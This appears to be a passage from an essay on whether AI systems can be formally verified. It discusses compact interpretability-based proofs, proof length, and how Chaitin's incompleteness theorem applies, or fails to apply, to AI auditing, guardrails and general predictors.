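"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small single-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but this soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10^18 lists of ten.

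An explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Suppose, to simplify, that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number in the list and then copies that number to its output. The prover can check from the weights how strongly attention favours the larger of any two numbers, and how reliably the network copies each number. The 64 possible numbers form only 4,096 pairs, however long the lists are. The prover uses these checks to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network.

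*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general method in which a program called a verifier takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a lower limit on the model's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. Unlike the limits from description length, this one doesn't depend on a random sample and has no failure probability. If the explanation is inaccurate, the limit falls further below the true accuracy, so the gap also tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues used this method to write proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, where length means the amount of computation needed to check them. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also used the method.

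The method is far from working on a language model. The transformers in the experiment lacked several standard components, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The proofs also led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation leaves small remainders in the weights that follow no known pattern, and a proof must allow for them all pushing in the same direction. If 100 remainders can each shift a score by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 1, although remainders with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. In a deeper network, these allowances build up across layers until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the typical case, which might work on larger models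 but would no longer be proofs.

### Proof length as a rival measure

These cases suggest measuring auditability by the length of the shortest proof that a system has a stated property. This measure distinguishes five-state machines that need a few lines of arithmetic from those that need thousands of lines of Coq. It also fits the approved list, whose proof is long but routine, and the 215-state machine, for which ZF has no proof of any length. It is useful for designed software because proof length in the seL4 project was roughly proportional to the work people put in.

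The length of a proof about a system depends on the property being proved. It may be trivial to prove that a filter always gives an answer and very hard to prove that it blocks every request for a password. Proof length also depends on the axioms and on what counts as length. The Busy Beaver proof is about 38,000 lines of Coq, but checking it means going through 181 million machines, which at first took 13 hours on a laptop.

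The length of the shortest proof is also usually unknown. A known proof gives only an upper limit on it, just as a compressed file gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. If no one has found a proof, there may still be a short one, or there may be none.

A person does not need to read a proof that a machine has checked. For the Busy Beaver result, someone who trusts Coq needs to read only one 121-line file, which contains the theorem and the definitions it uses. AI models are now helping to write formal proofs, including those for the most recent record machines. If this continues, long proofs will become easy to produce as well as to check, and their length will be a poorer measure of human effort. The auditor will still have to decide whether the statement and its assumptions describe the right thing.

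Writing a formal specification may be the hardest part of verifying an AI system. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, and the seL4 kernel has a formal specification, but nobody has a comparable definition of an unsafe message. The people who labelled the BeaverTails dataset disagreed about almost one case in five. Before anyone could prove that a filter blocks every unsafe message, somebody would have to settle those cases and express the answer as a formal rule.

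## What incompleteness theorems say about verifying complex systems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a checkable set of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some recent writers on AI have argued from this result that nobody can fully verify systems above a certain complexity. If they were right, description length would set a limit on auditing that no amount of work could overcome. Their arguments mostly rely on a later theorem by Gregory Chaitin about description length.

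### Chaitin's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough for a program to check any proof. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Chaitin's theorem states that every sound formal system has a threshold such that, when n is above it, the system cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any particular string x.

1. Pick a number n and write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system, shortest first.
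2. Let the program stop at the first proof of a statement "K(x) > n", whatever the string x is, and print that x.
3. Suppose the proof checker and the search instructions take 10,000 bits. Writing down n takes about 2 log₂ n more, so for n = 10,100 the whole program has about 10,027 bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, the complexity of x would be above 10,100, because the system is sound. But a program of 10,027 bits would have printed x, so its complexity would be at most 10,027.
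5. The program therefore never stops, which means that the system contains no such proof.

The argument also works for every larger n. It is the same as the argument that K is uncomputable, but with a search through proofs in place of a program that computes K.

Most of the statements that the system cannot prove are true. Fewer than one in 2^9,000 strings of 20,000 bits have a complexity of 10,100 or less, and the system may well be able to prove this. So the results of 20,000 coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity above 10,100, but the system cannot prove it for any particular series of tosses.

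Upper limits on K are different, because anyone who has found a short program for x can prove that it works by running it. But above the threshold nobody can prove that no short description exists. Error certificates are valid without such a proof, but a developer whose adaptor takes a million bits cannot prove that no program of 20,000 bits prints the same adaptor, so a much better certificate might exist. (With a less powerful decoder that always finishes, one could in principle settle the question by trying every shorter codeword.)

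Chaitin concluded more broadly that a theorem cannot be more complex than the axioms that prove it. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that this reading is wrong, and his case seems decisive. The 10,000 bits in the proof above guarantee a threshold beyond which the system cannot prove such statements, but it may stop being able to prove them much earlier. More complicated axioms need not help either, because adding any number of definitions makes a system longer without enabling it to prove anything new about K.

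The metaphor also confuses the length of a statement with the size of the number it mentions. If we compare axioms and theorems as texts, simple axioms can prove theorems of any complexity. For example, the axiom that everything equals itself implies N = N for a number N with a million random digits.

Raatikainen traces the true threshold to the first program, in whatever order one lists them, that runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. The system could then never rule out that this program will one day print x. This is not quite right, because the system might still prove that the program would print only a 1 if it ever halted. But his constructions show how much the threshold depends on how one numbers the programs. One contrived numbering makes it zero for every sound theory from very weak arithmetic up to standard set theory, and another makes it as large as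 one likes. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) tries to save as much of Chaitin's moral as logic allows, but notes that nobody had yet found a satisfactory measure of a theory's weight.

### Complex behaviour that is easy to certify

To apply the theorem to AI, one might write each behaviour of a system as a string x and let a policy determine which strings comply. Suppose there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high complexity K(x). By Chaitin's argument, any fixed sound verifier has a threshold for n above which it cannot certify any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n", although infinitely many such statements are true. This may seem to imply that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour of high complexity, however much computing power it has.

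A verifier that cannot prove that a string x is both compliant and complex may still be able to prove that x is compliant, because the unprovable part is the claim about complexity. For example, the policy "x ends in 0" allows arbitrarily complex strings, since one can add a 0 to any string, but a verifier can certify every compliant string by checking its last bit. If x is a million coin tosses followed by a 0, the verifier cannot prove that x is complex, but the policy does not require it to.

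If we repeat Chaitin's proof with "x ends in 0" alone, the search program stops almost immediately and prints a very simple string, such as "0". A short program can print a simple string without contradiction. The original proof produces a contradiction only because the statement its program searches for includes the claim that x is complex.

The same is true of every decidable policy, meaning one for which some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether x complies. Examples are "the answer contains none of these 1,000 phrases" and "the payment is below the customer's limit". If x complies, the algorithm's run is a finite list of steps that ends in "yes", and any formal system with basic arithmetic can prove that this run occurs by checking each step. So one fixed verifier is enough for all compliant strings. The length of its proofs depends on how long the algorithm runs, and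 there is no complexity threshold.

Developers can sometimes extend this to everything a system will ever output. Suppose they put a small program between a language model and its users, which replaces any answer containing one of the 1,000 phrases with a fixed refusal. Proving that no user will ever receive one of those phrases from this program requires examining only the small program. The billions of weights behind it play no part in the proof. (The proof does not show that the answers are harmless, since a list of phrases is a poor definition of harm.)

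Some policies cannot be verified completely, for example "this program never prints the password, whatever its input". By the same reasoning as in Rice's theorem, no fixed sound verifier can certify every program that complies with such a policy. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to it as a list would make it complete. Only finitely many programs have a complexity below any given number, so however high that number is, the verifier misses some compliant programs at or above it.

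But complexity is not what makes those programs hard to verify. If a program prints "no" and stops, appending a million random bits that the computer never reads makes its text very complex, but the program is still trivial to check. The 215-state machine in the previous section has a short description, but ZF can neither prove nor disprove that it halts.

One proposed remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each behaviour, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This does not avoid Chaitin's theorem. A checker that accepts x whenever someone supplies a valid proof is itself a fixed verifier, because a program could go through all pairs of strings and proofs and list the ones it accepts. Attached proofs therefore cannot establish "K(x) > n" above the threshold either. If the policy is decidable, a fixed verifier could already determine whether x complies without an attached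 proof. Attached proofs could establish more if they were allowed to use new axioms, but somebody would have to judge whether those axioms are true.

A practical advantage of the remedy is that checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. This matters more as AI models take over the finding. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, compared with 200,000 for the original seL4 proof. The libraries are ordinary software that nobody designed to be proved correct, so length alone did not prevent verification, at least for the properties chosen.

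### Guardrails and forbidden prompts

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) states a theorem that for any checker, there is a truth related to the forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. This might seem to apply directly to guardrails, since they have to recognise forbidden prompts. Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST, the US standards agency where he works, presented this in June 2026 as a mathematical proof. Its announcement quotes him as saying there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

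In his discussion, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of such a truth, but the truth in his proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". He has therefore proved Chaitin's theorem for the special case of forbidden prompts. A filter may still be able to block a prompt even if it cannot establish how compressible the prompt is.

The proof even assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, because its search goes through them one at a time. With such a program, a checker could confirm that any forbidden prompt is forbidden by waiting for it to appear on the list.

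The conclusion about guardrails is also false as a general claim. A filter that blocks every prompt needs only one rule, and no prompt can evade it. The list of a million approved messages in the previous section lets some messages through but is almost as strict. Developers find it difficult to block harmful prompts while letting nearly all harmless ones through. A theorem about this difficulty would need a condition on how many harmless prompts the filter accepts, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't include one.

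Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. As with Rice's theorem, this limit makes a complete check possible in principle. He points out that nobody has the resources to test all the prompts, but this has nothing to do with incompleteness.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. He recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This seems sensible, and the best support for it is the record of successful attacks. For example, Vassilev reports that attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time in a large public competition in 2025.

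### Certifying every program at once

*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (Buono, 2026) considers a method that takes any program, generates a certificate for it and checks the certificate. The method must always finish, and it must certify every program that has a given property and no program that lacks it. Such a method would decide the property for all programs, which Rice's theorem rules out unless every program has the property or none does. The argument is correct, and it applies to any AI auditing tool whose makers promise the right answer about every possible program.

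Buono's main example is less convincing. It concerns programs that solve SAT in polynomial time. SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Such programs exist only if P = NP, which is still an open question. If P ≠ NP, there are no such programs to certify, and a method that certifies nothing meets all of Buono's conditions. So his theorem can hold for this property only if P = NP.

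He nevertheless infers that the obstacle can extend to a single program. Certifying one fast SAT solver would prove that P = NP, which would have consequences for a whole class of other problems. But this would still be a single proof, and a checker could confirm it without being able to decide the same question for every other program. Likewise, the developers of seL4 did not need a method that works for all kernels.

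### Predictors that learn every simple sequence

Chaitin's argument limits verification when only a complex system can have the desired property. Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that learning to predict every sufficiently simple sequence is such a property.

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next bit. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. He allows it unlimited data, memory and computing time, and asks how long it must be to learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate.

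A predictor that can learn every sequence with an n-bit program must have at least about n bits itself. Putnam's argument against computable versions of Solomonoff induction turns any such predictor into a program for a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. If the predictor has 500 bits and the extra instructions take 100, this program has 600 bits. So no 500-bit predictor can learn all the sequences with 600-bit programs.

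A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every infinite sequence generated by a program of at most n bits. Legg's construction stores h, the number of such programs that generate infinite sequences. After reading k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 bits, using h to determine when to stop waiting for the rest. It then predicts with the first of these h programs whose output matches the bits it has read. There are finitely many candidates, so the data eventually rule out all the wrong ones. Storing h takes about n bits, and the other instructions add a constant and a term that grows with the logarithm of n.

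Legg then applies Chaitin's method. Suppose that, for some large n, a sound formal system could prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences. A program could search through the proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The search program is only about 2 log₂ n bits long, plus a fixed number of bits, but the predictor it prints has a complexity of at least about n. This is a contradiction once n exceeds some limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

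This argument works where the one about compliance failed because a predictor must be complex to learn all these sequences, whereas a string can end in 0 without being complex. The search would therefore have to print something too complex for it to produce. It follows that very general predictors exist whose generality no given formal system can prove. Legg concludes that developing such predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorem does not rule out proving other facts about them, such as that their output always passes a particular filter.

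### Short learners and long trained systems

Legg's result rules out a short predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity, but it does not rule out a short program that is generally capable. The sequences that only long predictors can learn are also extremely slow to compute, and excluding them changes the result completely.

Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the k-th bit in fewer than 2^k steps for all large enough k. Almost any sequence that people could compute in practice meets this condition. After reading k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most k bits for 2^(k+1) steps each, and predicts with the first one that fits. The predictor is therefore short and very general, and the proof of its generality is only a paragraph long. But it is useless in practice, because after 100 bits it would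 have to run more than 10^30 programs for more than 10^30 steps each. Computing time therefore seems to be the more serious constraint on a short and generally capable system.

Learning from data also changes how long a program needs to be. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits can generate a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. Yet a very short predictor can learn the sequence by finding the shortest repeating pattern that fits what it has read so far and continuing that pattern. Once it has seen the million bits twice, it makes no more mistakes. The predictor's program doesn't have to contain the million bits because the data supplies them.

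Legg's lower limit applies to the program before it processes any data, and a trained system can be far more complex. His theorem is therefore consistent with short training scripts that produce very large models.

However, the long predictor in Legg's construction needs h, which depends on which programs keep producing output forever. In general, a predictor cannot work this out from the sequence it is reading, so learning does not remove the lower limit for the hardest sequences.
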